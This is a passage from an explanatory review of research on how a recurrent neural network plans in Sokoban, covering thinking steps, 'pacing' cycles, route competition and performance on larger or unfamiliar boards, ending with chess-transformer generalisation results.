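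Bush and colleagues also changed levels while the agent was playing. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found a new route in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in only three of five. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones. Winner-takes-all competition could explain this, because an established route would suppress a new one before it could grow. Nobody has tested this explanation.

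These examples come from levels the team designed to make the plans easy to see. They show that the network can revise a plan for a good reason, but not how often it does so or whether it compares the old plan with the new one.

The evidence against search comes mainly from the 2024 study, in which Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan. They trained probes to predict the network's own estimate of its future reward. Probes covering the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in this estimate, but they probably just counted the squares the agent still had to cross, since every step reduces the reward. Probes covering one square at a time explained between 41.0% and 79.2%, depending on the layer. The team looked for signs that these single-square probes were detecting the values of different plans and found none.

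The comparison of thinking time used A*, a standard search algorithm. A* explores positions in order of the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance left. Here, the estimate was the sum of each box's distance to its nearest target. The paper's text reports no correlation between the number of positions A* explored and the number of thinking steps the DRC needed, but the caption of the relevant chart mentions a weak one.

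The comparison with A* is weak evidence that the DRC doesn't use any form of search. A* explores one whole-board position at a time, but the DRC extends routes for several boxes at once, from both ends. A level with many possible box arrangements could therefore take A* a long time and the DRC only a few ticks. The 2024 study acknowledges that the DRC might be searching with a different heuristic.

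The mechanism found later allows a more detailed comparison. The table bases this comparison on the four parts that Taufeeque and colleagues consider necessary for a search algorithm.

| Part | A* | DRC |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the state | The whole board | A separate route for each box |
| Model of what actions do | The rules of the game | Extension kernels and stopping signals |
| Rule for what to explore next | Lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance left | Straight on before turning, with a tendency to head for boxes and targets |
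| Way to choose a plan | Shortest complete route | Strongest activity in the path channels |

The later study found the competing routes that the 2024 study had missed. It also suggests why the probes found no separate value for each plan. The strength of a route's activity may serve as the route's value, since obstacles weaken the activity and the strongest route wins. The team calls this strength analogous to a value function, which estimates how good each option is in a search algorithm. In their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they more cautiously call it "sort of a value function".

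One of the team's own experiments supports the caution. They wrote two unfinished routes for the same box into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven. Each was two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose activity was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route was instead three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

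The six extra pushes on the longer route would reduce the reward by 0.6 points, so a value that tracked reward should have favoured the shorter route both times. The network instead selects a route that reaches the target early and with strong activity. In normal play this is usually the shorter route, because routes grow about one square at a time and shorter ones connect sooner. This rule of thumb is useful for choosing between routes, but it doesn't predict how much reward each one will bring.

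Whether the DRC searches therefore depends partly on whether this rule counts as evaluation. The 2024 definition allows rules of thumb, so by that definition the DRC searches when a single box has several possible routes. It generates the routes, weakens those that hit obstacles and selects the strongest.

The evidence is much weaker for levels that are hard because the boxes affect one another. The known competition is between directions on one square. No experiment has shown the network holding two complete solutions, such as two orders for moving the boxes, and choosing the better one. Bush and colleagues' examples show that plans can change when two boxes conflict, but how this happens is only partly known.

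Taufeeque and colleagues also cannot say what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes the chosen route for no good reason. The 21 unlabelled channels, which seem to matter mainly on harder levels, may explain some of this behaviour.

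## Which Sokoban levels benefit from extra thinking steps

The DRC builds its routes over several ticks but must choose an action every three ticks, so early in a level it often acts on an unfinished plan. Thinking steps, during which the agent stands still, give it time to continue planning. In 2019, before anyone had read a plan from the network, Guez and colleagues used thinking steps as one of three behavioural tests for planning.

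The DRC also did well on the other two tests, which covered unfamiliar levels and small training sets. After a billion game steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the unfiltered test levels, while three networks with planning structure built into their design solved between 56% and 84%. DRC(3,3) trained only on levels with four boxes, but its solve rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its solve rate was 6.5% lower on test levels than on training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5% for the smaller DRC(1,1).

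These results are weak evidence of planning. A ResNet solved 96% of the test levels, and a plain convolutional network solved 92%. All these networks apply the same filters to every square, so they can learn a local rule once and use it anywhere on the board. That would help with new layouts whether or not the network plans. The thinking-time test is more informative because it changes only the amount of computation on the same board.

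### How much thinking time helps

Guez and colleagues tested five trained DRCs on the same 5,000 medium levels. When they forced the agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, the solve rate rose by about 5%. A plain LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory is not laid out like the board, showed no such gain.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that six thinking steps raised the solve rate of their own DRC(3,3) on medium validation levels by 4.7%. The gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The 4.7% is separate from the result of Guez and colleagues' earlier ten-step test, which used a different network. The two are easy to confuse because the 2024 paper reports the 4.7% and credits Guez and colleagues with the finding in the same sentence.

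Without thinking steps, the later network solves 76.6% of the medium validation levels. If the 4.7% gain from six steps is in percentage points, the net gain equals about one-fifth of the levels the network fails without them. The network already solves 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

The gain is probably also larger because of how Guez and colleagues built the medium set. They used levels that a DRC(1,1) failed to solve when they wiped its memory at every game step, so the set favours levels that need more computation than fits into one step. A gain of about 5% on these levels is weak evidence about the gain on Sokoban levels in general.

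### Levels that gain

Levels with long solutions tend to need more thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by the fewest thinking steps the network needed to solve them, and the groups that needed more steps had longer optimal solutions on average. This doesn't show what the network uses the time for, since a longer solution also gives the network more chances to make a mistake.

The network solves some levels with six thinking steps but not with none. In these levels, without thinking steps, it pushes its first box onto a target about four steps too early, and much earlier than it does in an average level. With six thinking steps, it avoids this mistake.

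Extra thinking steps can change the order in which the agent moves the boxes. One of the study's examples has boxes A, B and C with matching targets a, b and c. Without thinking steps, the agent starts by pushing C one square to the right. When it then tries to push A to a, it blocks B's way to b and loses the level. After six thinking steps, it pushes A to a first, which leaves room for B and then C.

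Bush and colleagues tested how the time needed depends on plan length. They built more levels in which a hasty push blocks a corridor, with corridors 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares long.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

The agent needed one more thinking step, or three ticks, for every four additional squares. That is a little over one square per tick, close to what we would expect if small filters extend the path one square at a time. The estimate is rough because it rests on four lengths and a threshold of half the levels.

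The decoded plans show why the agent needs this time. In the longest corridors, the agent first plans to push the nearer box onto its target. Meanwhile, a planned path grows backwards from the box at the far end. When this path reaches the mouth of the corridor, the agent changes its first push and moves the nearer box out of the way. It solved all the longest levels after five thinking steps, but none when it had to act at once.

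### Levels that do not gain

If the network already solves a level, thinking time can change only how quickly it does so. In one medium level, six thinking steps let the agent avoid a roundabout walk before its first push. In another, they make its solution slower, because it pushes box B first and then has to go back for the other three.

A hasty plan is good enough when the agent's first moves are the same as in a complete plan, or when the agent can undo them. The network can then work out the rest while the agent walks to the first box. The corridor levels are hard partly because the agent starts close to the tempting box, so the network doesn't have that extra time to plan.

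In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) give evidence that networks finish their plans as they play. They trained Sokoban agents built from the same kind of recurrent layer as the DRC, but ran each layer only once per game step. Some agents kept their memory between steps, while others reset it at every step. They also varied the number of layers while keeping the total computation per step roughly constant.

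With the smallest computing budget, agents with memory did best with four layers, while those without memory did best with eight and still played much worse. Across all three budgets, agents with memory did best with only two to four layers, while the largest agents without memory were still improving with 16 layers.

The team also used the probes designed by Bush and colleagues to compare two agents with memory. The four-layer agent had a more complete plan of its own movements at the start, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few game steps, and the two performed almost identically. So in most of these levels, starting with a less complete plan did not hurt the two-layer agent's final result. An early push could still have made a few levels unsolvable without changing the average much.

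Extra thinking steps don't help the network solve every level. Taufeeque and colleagues show two levels from outside the Boxoban collection that it fails with every number of thinking steps they tried, although it finds reasonable partial solutions. In another level, the network keeps trying to push two boxes onto the same target. It has plenty of time to detect the conflict, so the problem is the plan it has settled on.

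Too many thinking steps can also hurt performance. The network solves one level with anything from 0 to 16 thinking steps but fails it with 32 or more. During training, it rarely if ever received the same board that many times in a row, so its memory may drift into states that its later layers handle badly. However, another level becomes solvable only after 128 thinking steps.

### How the plan changes during thinking steps

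Bush and colleagues studied what the network does with extra thinking time by making their agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes and decoding its plan after each of the 15 ticks. The probes' macro F1 scores for both the agent's path and the boxes' routes rose over the ticks in all three layers.

Taufeeque and colleagues also measured plan length by following the chain of predicted pushes from each box. Plans became longer and more accurate with thinking time, including between the ticks of a single step. The smaller DRC(1,1) improved its plans too, but the levels it solved only with more thinking did not have longer solutions, which suggests that its planning range is limited.

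These accuracy scores compare the decoded plan with what the agent goes on to do, not with a correct solution, so they would also rise if the network became more committed to a bad plan. The scores show that the plan gets closer to the agent's later behaviour, and the higher solve rate shows that this behaviour has improved.

Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Looped Actor*. They trained a different network, a small transformer that applies the same block of layers up to 16 times before each action and keeps no memory between actions. They computed optimal solutions to 50,000 Boxoban levels and trained probes to predict which box an optimal solution would push, and in which direction, at various points in the future.

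| Push in the optimal solution | Probe accuracy after 1 loop | After 16 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 50% | 75% |
| 4th | 30% | 45% |
| 16th | 27% | 30% |

A probe that received only the encoded board predicted the next push with 27% accuracy and the 16th with 16%. Random guessing among the 16 combinations of box and direction would be right about 6% of the time. The network therefore has some information about distant pushes after a single loop, but further loops mostly improve its information about near ones. Because the probes predict optimal pushes, their rising accuracy means that the network gains information about good moves and does not just settle on a choice. Rusch and colleagues did not edit these representations, so the probes do not show that the network acts on them.

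### When the benefit appears in training

Taufeeque and colleagues compared solve rates with eight thinking steps and with none throughout training. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million game steps, or about 3.5% of the full run. It grew a little more until about 200 million game steps, then slowly declined on medium levels but not on hard ones.

They speculate that the network learns when it needs to think on medium levels and becomes less hasty by default. For example, it can pace before a push to gain extra computation without a forced pause. Its improvement without thinking steps probably contributes too. Its solve rate on medium levels without them rose from 47.9% after 100 million game steps to 76.6% at the end of training, leaving less than half as many failed levels that extra thinking could help solve.

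Bush and colleagues saved copies of the network early in training and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved with five extra thinking steps but failed without them. The more accurately new probes could read a copy's plan, the more levels the extra steps helped it solve.

That count leaves out levels the network solved without extra thinking steps but failed with them, so it would show a gain even if the extra steps hurt as often as they helped.

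In a second, more specific comparison, the team measured how much the accuracy of each saved copy's plan rose between the first and 15th tick. Copies that improved their plans during the pause also tended to solve more levels after it. This links the benefit to what happens during the thinking steps, but the evidence comes from a single training run. Comparing several networks that play equally well but differ in how much their plans improve would separate the effect of planning from that of general skill.

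### Whether the gain could come from settling

Extra thinking steps could help even a recurrent network that does not plan. At the start of a level, its memory contains nothing about the board, and its activations may change a lot over the first few ticks whatever it is computing. The final stage, which turns the memory into an action, may work better once the activations have settled.

The LSTM tested by Guez and colleagues is some evidence against this, because its memory also has to settle, yet it did not benefit from extra thinking steps. However, LSTMs of this kind are much weaker at Sokoban, and they may fail for reasons that more time to settle would not fix.

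Dang and Rawlinson (2025), in *HRM-Agent*, show how hard it is to tell settling and planning apart from the outside. They trained a recurrent network with about 540,000 parameters to reach goals in mazes whose doors open and close at random. The network updates its internal state several times before each action. In one version, it starts from the final state of the previous game step, and in the other it starts from a random state every time. The measure of settling is the mean squared difference between the state after update i and the state after the last update, N:

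distance(i) = mean of (zᵢ − z_N)²

When the network carried its state forward, this distance started smaller, and in the random mazes it also shrank faster. It was larger just after a door opened or closed. Dang and Rawlinson take this as evidence that the state contains a path to the goal, which the network reuses until the maze changes.

But a network without any plan could produce the same pattern. Two consecutive boards are nearly identical, so their final states should be similar too, and a moving door makes both less similar. The study did not probe the state for a path or edit the state. Both versions reached the goal in about 99% of episodes, so the network did not need the carried state to play well. However, four of five training runs in the random mazes learned faster with it.

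The results of Rusch and colleagues fit a plain warm-up less well. Their network stops looping when its output settles, which it detects by comparing the probabilities it gives to each action after successive loops:

D_KL(p_(ℓ−1) ‖ p_ℓ) < τ

Here p_ℓ is the set of action probabilities after loop ℓ, D_KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and τ is a fixed threshold. In episodes that the network went on to solve, the average number of loops needed to settle rose from 6 with one push remaining to more than 10 with 19 remaining. This suggests that settling is not only a warm-up, which should take about as long on every board. In failed episodes, there was no clear relationship between the number of loops and the number of pushes remaining.

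The extra loops also improved play. Versions that always ran four or eight loops solved substantially fewer levels than the adaptive version, while one that always ran 16 matched it. The study also reports that its network beat a DRC(3,3) without memory between game steps. The team had removed that memory to make the comparison fair, so the result does not apply to the usual DRC.

Settling and planning can be the same process. The DRC's planned routes compete until one set remains, which from the outside would look like the network settling. To show that extra time helps by improving the plan, the experiments have to show that the network lacks a particular piece of the plan when it acts too soon, and that supplying that piece has the same effect as waiting.

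The corridor levels come closest to distinguishing planning from a general warm-up. A path that grows square by square would take longer to complete in a longer corridor, but a general warm-up would not obviously take longer. The edits that Bush and colleagues made at the mouth of the corridor supplied the missing piece of the plan and could replace thinking steps.

The team designed those levels to penalize hasty moves, and nobody has shown the same for the ordinary medium levels behind the 5% gain. Researchers could test this by giving the network six thinking steps, then resetting the path channels to their values at the start of the pause just before the network makes its first move. Most of the gain should disappear if it came from a better plan, but remain if it came from a warm-up elsewhere in the network.

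## Pacing: how the Sokoban agent gains time to think

Forced thinking steps help the DRC on some levels, but the network that Taufeeque's team trained has no action for standing still, so it can delay a push only by walking. In one medium level, the agent goes down, up, down, up and down again without touching a box, then solves the level. When given six thinking steps, it plays the same solution without the extra walking.

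Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) called this behaviour pacing in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The paper was an early version of the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, and the team later added more tests. Their blog post, *Pacing outside the box*, defines pacing as anything that creates a cycle in the sequence of game states, returning the agent and every box to where they were.

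Each step of the walk incurs a 0.1-point penalty, the same as a useful step. Training also discounts future reward by 3% per step, so the 10 points for finishing a level 30 steps away are worth about 4.0 at the start. A four-step cycle cuts this to about 3.6. The cycle therefore loses the agent about 0.4 points in penalties and roughly the same amount through delay. The agent can make up this loss only if it then solves more levels or finds shorter solutions.

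### Purpose or accident

Taufeeque and colleagues hypothesize that training reinforced these walks because each step gives the network three more ticks to plan before a push it may be unable to undo. In their conference talk, they describe the agent as "waiting for the eureka moment". Pacing could help only a network with memory, so the ResNet would gain nothing from it.

The rival explanation is that cycles are accidents. For example, the agent's false start in the level with two equally good paths forms a six-step cycle, but the agent may have turned back only because its plan changed after it set off. Such cycles would also be most common when the plan is unfinished, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

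Reward alone can teach an agent to take actions that only buy thought, as Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, show mathematically. Their model adds "thought actions", which change the agent's internal state but leave the world as it is and earn nothing. A round of training that improves the policy selects a thought action only if

γ · v(s, τ′) > r(s, a) + γ · v(s′, τ) for every ordinary action a

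Here s is the current state of the world and τ is the agent's internal state. The thought action changes τ to τ′, while an ordinary action a yields reward r and changes s to s′. The function v is the agent's expected future reward under its present policy, and γ is the discount factor. The inequality can hold only if the present policy gets more reward from τ′ than from τ, so the agent must already be able to act better after thinking.

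Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a row of ten squares that has a goal at the right-hand end. The agent has two internal states. At first, it always walks away from the goal in one state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, it switches to the better state before it moves. After four rounds it does this only when far from the goal, and after ten it never does. A fully optimal policy never takes thought actions, because it already chooses the right move without them.

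Unlike this model, the DRC computes during every step, including useful ones, so pacing is better than walking towards a box only when the agent might otherwise commit too early. The example still shows how training can produce thinking that depends on the position, and why pacing might become rarer as the network's first choices improve.

### When cycles start and what happens to the plan

The team recorded 13,702 cycles on medium validation levels, after merging overlapping ones. If these came from all 50,000 levels in the set, there was about one cycle for every four levels. Most cycles began in the first five steps. The talk gives a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3, so a minority began much later.

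If the agent paces to gain time to think, we would expect it to pace early in a level, when a hasty first push can make the level unsolvable. But early pacing fits the rival explanation just as well, because the agent's plans change most at that stage.

The team then used their probe for box directions to compare the plan inside and outside cycles. Plans tend to improve quickly at the start of a level whatever the agent is doing, so a simple comparison would have attributed some of this early improvement to cycles. The team therefore paired each step in a cycle with a step outside any cycle that had the same step number in a random episode.

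| Measure | Levels | Cycles | Matched steps outside cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the plan where the cycle starts | Hard | 51.13% | 68.13% |
| Gain in F1 score per step | Hard | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | Hard | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |
| Gain in F1 score per step | Medium | 1.40 points | 0.84 points |

Cycles therefore begin when the plan is unusually poor for that stage of the level. The faster improvement during cycles is less informative, because a poor plan has more room to improve. On the hard levels, the plans in cycles start about 49 points short of a perfect score and the matched plans about 32 points short. Both gaps shrink by roughly 2% per step, so walking in a circle does not seem to speed up planning. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which is only that the agent paces when it has a lot of planning left to do.

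Matching by time step also does not make the levels equally difficult. Hard levels could produce both poor plans and cycles without one causing the other. A plan that the agent is about to abandon gets a low F1 score, so we would also expect low scores if the agent turned round because its plan changed.

On average, the plan improves clearly faster during cycles than at other times, but in some cycles it improves no faster. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues take this as a sign that some cycles are accidental.

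### Replacing the walk with waiting

If the agent paces to gain time to think, it should not need to pace when given that time at the start. Giving it six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles that would otherwise have begun in the first five steps. For the smaller DRC(1,1) network, extra thinking removed about 60%. The team attributes the smaller reduction to this network planning less well, so that a larger share of its cycles are accidental.

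A second intervention can be used at any point in the level. Just as the agent was about to start a cycle of N steps, the team made it stand still for N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, about the length of a typical solution. In 82.39% of cases, it began no new cycle in the N steps after the pause.

The network sees a slightly different board at every step of a real cycle, but the same board throughout the pause. Since the later moves usually match anyway, the places the agent visits on its walk mostly don't matter, and the walk helps by giving the network time. The 60% figure may understate the similarity, because a single different step among the 30 counts as a mismatch.

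Neither intervention rules out the rival explanation, that the agent turns back because its plan changes. A pause would let the plan change before the agent sets off, so the cycle would disappear in that case too. A better test would deny the agent the extra time. When a cycle is about to begin, researchers could force the agent to take the step it would otherwise have taken after the cycle. If the agent then lost more levels, the extra time had been useful, whereas if it did equally well, the cycle was a detour.

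### Retraining with a cheaper way to wait

The team also trained new DRC(3,3) networks that could choose to do nothing. The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, and the penalty for doing nothing was set at 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. They trained three networks at each setting, for 800 million game steps each. If an agent walks in order to wait, it should switch to standing still when that carries a smaller penalty, but it has no obvious reason to switch if it walks in circles by accident.

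The less the agents were penalized for standing still, the more often they did it. The total number of steps spent in cycles, including steps spent standing still, stayed about constant or fell slightly, so waiting had replaced some of the walking. This is better evidence of purpose than the earlier tests, because here the agents chose to wait and were not forced to. Some walking in circles remained, and the team suggests that a small fraction of cycles is accidental.

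Solve rates on medium levels fell from 70% to 60% across these networks. The team describes their performance as similar, but failures rose by a third. The original network solved 66.6% of medium levels after 500 million steps and 70.4% after a billion, so 70% is normal for this amount of training and 60% is low. A weaker network may pace for different reasons, which makes the constant total harder to interpret.

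The constant total is also a little surprising. If the agents were taking time to think, a lower penalty for waiting should have led them to take more. The team expected no increase, because every step is still penalized and a quick solution remains best. But when waiting carries half the penalty of a move, it can also be a way to put off the larger penalty. Hanna and Corrado assume that rewards are never negative precisely to exclude thinking whose only purpose is delay. Some of the extra waiting may have been this kind of delay.

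Some cycles cannot help the agent solve the level. When the agent has made a level unsolvable, it often walks in circles until time runs out. The retraining results exclude all cycles after the last box placement, since their number would depend mostly on the time limit. Cycles in the first five steps of a level are better evidence of planning than cycles that start late, because few of them are likely to come from unsolvable levels.

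### Does the network detect that its plan is unfinished?

The agent paces only on some boards. The network may detect when its plan is unfinished, or it may have learned to pace on boards that look hard, whether or not its plan is finished.

Pacing must depend on something in the network's memory as well as the look of the board, because most early cycles disappear after six thinking steps even though the board has not changed. This could be the state of the plan, or something simpler, such as a rough record of how long the network has been processing this board.

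The team trained a probe to predict from the network's whole memory whether the agent was currently in a cycle. This Pacing probe reached an F1 score of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a probe that always predicted a cycle. The team concluded that the network does not represent whether the agent is in a cycle.

That result is weak evidence about whether the network detects an unfinished plan. The probes' training data left out the first five steps of every level, when most cycles begin. The labels also marked whether a step belongs to a cycle, which depends partly on where the agent goes next, rather than whether the plan is unfinished. An agent can have an unfinished plan while walking usefully towards a box. A better probe would predict whether more thinking time would change the agent's next push.

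The network may not need a separate signal that its plan is unfinished. None of the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues could label marks a plan as finished or unfinished. The agent moves in the direction currently planned for its square. While the network is still choosing between box routes, that direction could keep changing, and the agent would walk back and forth until the network settled on one.

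In that case, pacing would depend on the state of the plan without any part of the network explicitly representing that state. It would also be harder to classify pacing as purposeful or accidental. Each cycle would be a by-product of a changing plan, but training could have preserved the tendency to change direction before pushing because the delay helped on average. Nobody has tested this account.

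However the network does it, the benefit of pacing depends on which boards it paces on. *Learning When to Think* (2026) shows that when only some states benefit from more computation, an ideal policy that decides how much to compute in each state beats every fixed schedule with the same average amount. The paper's network learns when to stop computing as part of choosing its action. Over 12 tasks, it used an average of 3.3 of eight possible steps. Its reward was higher than with the best fixed amount of computation on seven tasks and lower on four.

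The DRC's own timing is far from ideal. On 6.87% of medium levels, it succeeds only when given six forced thinking steps, so on those levels it paced too little or not at all. On another 2.23%, the forced steps make it lose a level it otherwise solves. On 18.98%, it solves the level either way but earns more reward with the forced steps, partly because it no longer walks about first. On 50.16%, it solves the level for the same reward either way.

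*Pacing outside the box* points out that the penalty for each step can make it worthwhile to solve fewer levels more quickly. A network that paces too little could therefore have detected that its plan was unfinished and pushed a box anyway, because it would still solve most levels.

Editing the plan could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could take a level where the agent paces, run the network until its plan is complete, and copy the resulting path channels into a fresh run at the first step. The agent should then go straight to the first box if pacing depends on the plan, but still walk in a circle first if pacing depends on how the board looks or how long the network has been running.

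## Boards unlike those seen in training

Boards unlike those a network trained on are a natural test of whether it has learned an algorithm. A general procedure for working out moves should still work on them, while stored patterns should fail because none of them fits.

A position that never appeared in training can still resemble positions that did. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess transformer on positions from 10 million human games. Their largest network solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data. They conclude that it had not simply memorised positions. But the puzzles come from the same website as the training games and contain the same kinds of attack and defence, so the network could still have solved them using patterns it learned in training.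 A stricter test changes something that was constant in training, such as the size of the board or the starting arrangement of the pieces.

### What success and failure can show

A network may pass even a strict test on unfamiliar boards without planning, because some simple rules work on any board. For example, "push the box towards the target if the way is clear" applies to a Sokoban board of any size. The DRC would apply such a rule to new boards automatically, because it uses the same filters on every square.

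A network with a general procedure may also fail on a new board. The board might require planning beyond the network's range, just as an eight-digit calculator cannot add longer numbers even though its method of addition is correct. The network's last stage might also decode a sound plan incorrectly, or the board might have a different goal that the network cannot detect.

Researchers disagree about how well recurrent networks handle boards unlike those seen in training. Taufeeque and colleagues cite earlier work that treats success on unfamiliar boards as evidence of algorithmic reasoning. They also cite a 2024 study of maze-solving networks by Knutson and colleagues, who argue that recurrent networks of this kind generalise poorly and do not implement correct algorithms.

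The kind of failure is often more informative than the success rate. If a network can only plan up to a certain length, it should fail on boards that need longer plans. If it relies on shallow patterns, it should fail wherever the board looks unusual. If it lacks a concept, it should fail even on small boards that require that concept.

### Larger Sokoban levels

The DRC's recurrent layers can run on a board of any size, but its final stage accepts only 10-by-10 boards. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this stage with a much smaller module. Probes at every square predict the network's next action, and the module combines their predictions into one choice. The team fitted the module on 3,000 Boxoban levels to match the original stage's choices and left the recurrent layers unchanged.

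The module is a rough substitute for the original stage, choosing the same action only 77.9% of the time on medium validation levels. Most mismatches must be harmless or easy to recover from, because the network succeeds far more often than it would if every mismatch ruined the level. In that case, if mismatches were also independent, it would finish a 40-step solution less than once in 20,000 attempts. Some of the failures below may still come from the module rather than the plan.

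The team tested the adapted network on a public library of 23 level collections. The network solved 221 of 486 levels within the original size limits (45%), 38 of 203 with one dimension above 10 (19%), and 64 of 484 with both dimensions above 10 (13%).

Size explains only part of this decline, because the collections also differ greatly in difficulty. The table shows seven of them, where "large" means above 10 in both dimensions.

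| Collection | Levels | Solved | Large levels | Large levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitri & Yorick | 61 | 86.9% | 0 | – |
| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 60 | 85.0% | 19 | 73.7% |
| Simple Sokoban | 61 | 55.7% | 51 | 47.1% |
| Sokoban Jr. 2 | 54 | 48.1% | 40 | 45.0% |
| Microcosmos | 40 | 5.0% | 0 | – |
| Nabokosmos | 40 | 0.0% | 0 | – |
| Sokoban | 50 | 0.0% | 48 | 0.0% |

The network solves about half the large levels in Simple Sokoban and the two Sokoban Jr. collections, and almost none of the large levels in other collections. It also fails every level in Nabokosmos, which has no large levels. Dimitri & Yorick, the collection it does best on, was made for children. The collections it fails completely were also hard for the researchers.

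The successes are good evidence that the network learned a procedure that also works on unfamiliar boards. The largest boards it solved have 378 squares, almost four times as many as any board in its training. Extending routes one square at a time could explain this, but stored solutions to whole boards could not.

The failures on small boards need a different explanation, since the routes there are short. The network may lack a concept for some of the ways boxes interfere with each other. For example, on the level mentioned earlier, it keeps pushing two boxes onto the same target. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this failure to Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem for planners that pursue one goal at a time and undo one while achieving another. They rarely saw the DRC make this mistake on Boxoban levels, and they did not examine why it fails the small levels in the library.

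More time rarely helps. For most collections, two to four thinking steps solved a few more levels, and further steps added nothing.

### Where a long plan fades

Zig-zag levels test almost nothing but the agent's ability to handle a long solution. The agent has to push boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes, so the route is long but straightforward. Taufeeque and colleagues enlarged the level by adding lanes and making them longer. The network solved every size up to 15 by 15, which has five lanes, but none from 16 by 16 upwards. On the larger boards, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the rest of the route.

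Thinking steps helped in the corridor levels described earlier because the path needed more ticks to reach the agent. They did not help in the zig-zag levels, which suggests that the path stops growing there.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the likely reason in their 2025 study. They enlarged the level they had used to study pruning, in which one branch of the route runs into a wall. The network solves this level at 20 by 20 but fails at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. On the largest board, activity in the path channels faded as the route grew, and the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Boxes and targets are never far apart on the training boards, so training did not require the network to learn stronger connections.

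A simplified calculation shows how sensitive such a mechanism is. Suppose each extension passes on 85% of the activity on the previous square:

activity after n squares = 0.85ⁿ

If each square passes on 85% of the activity it receives, only about 9% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the connection strength by 1.2 raises the 85% to 102%, so the activity persists. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 119%, and the activity grows almost fourteenfold over the same distance. The real network limits how large its activations can become, but the connection must still be strong enough to keep activity from fading and weak enough to prevent runaway growth.

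The team tried this kind of correction without retraining the network. They scaled the weights that carry each recurrent layer's output to itself and the other layers by a factor of 1.2. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and the branching level up to 40 by 40. The paper's main text gives the factor that solved the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but its appendix gives it as 1.2. In the appendix, a factor of 1.4 leaves the plan stuck in a loop, unable to backtrack, while activity on other squares changes chaotically.

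The best explanation here is that the plan is too long for the mechanism. Scaling the weights lets the network solve these levels without teaching it anything new about Sokoban, so it must already have had a procedure that could solve them. But the extension kernels may not be the only weak point, because strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well. Even in the corrected network, plans fade again on much larger boards.

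The fading does not fully explain why the zig-zag limit is 15. A route through five lanes is much longer than 15 squares, so the network probably plans it in stages while it pushes the box. The limit may depend on the length of a single lane, which grows with the board. Adding lanes without lengthening them would test this.

### Missing agents, extra boxes and moving walls

Bush and colleagues changed the contents of levels instead of their size. In one set, they removed the agent, so no action could affect the board. They reasoned that a network that plans by connecting boxes to targets should still try to connect them on any board that has both.

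The decoded plans connected boxes to targets in these levels. The plan therefore does not depend on the network first computing the agent's next few moves. In some of the levels, however, the network later stopped representing any plan, and the team could not explain why.

The network's planning procedure carries over to levels with no agent, where it still builds box routes even though they are useless without anyone to push the boxes. We would expect this from extension kernels that grow routes from boxes and targets, whether or not an agent can carry them out.

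In another set, the team used five or six boxes with as many targets, and the network again planned routes between boxes and targets. This fits its ability to extend several routes at once and helps explain why DRCs can solve levels with more than four boxes, as Guez and colleagues found earlier.

Walls never move in training, so the levels with moving walls described earlier were unfamiliar to the network. When shorter routes opened up, the network failed to switch to some of them. This looks more like a missing concept than a plan that is too long, since training had never required the network to reconsider a workable route after the board changed.

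The team gives only five hand-built examples of each kind and no success rates. The examples show what the network can do on these boards, but not how reliably it does it.

### Chess positions with unfamiliar sets of pieces

The evidence for chess comes mainly from networks other than Leela, and most of it concerns their moves. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with about 270 million parameters to imitate the move that Stockfish 16 rated best in positions collected by Ruoss and colleagues. Unlike Leela, the transformer reads the position as a line of text and has no filter to remove illegal moves.

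The team first deleted about 2.5 million of the 528 million training positions. In these, a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on the same colour of square. Both can happen when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece. The team then tested the network on such boards, on shuffled starting positions, and on artificial boards full of knights and rooks.

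| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Shuffled (Chess960) starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
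| Boards full of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

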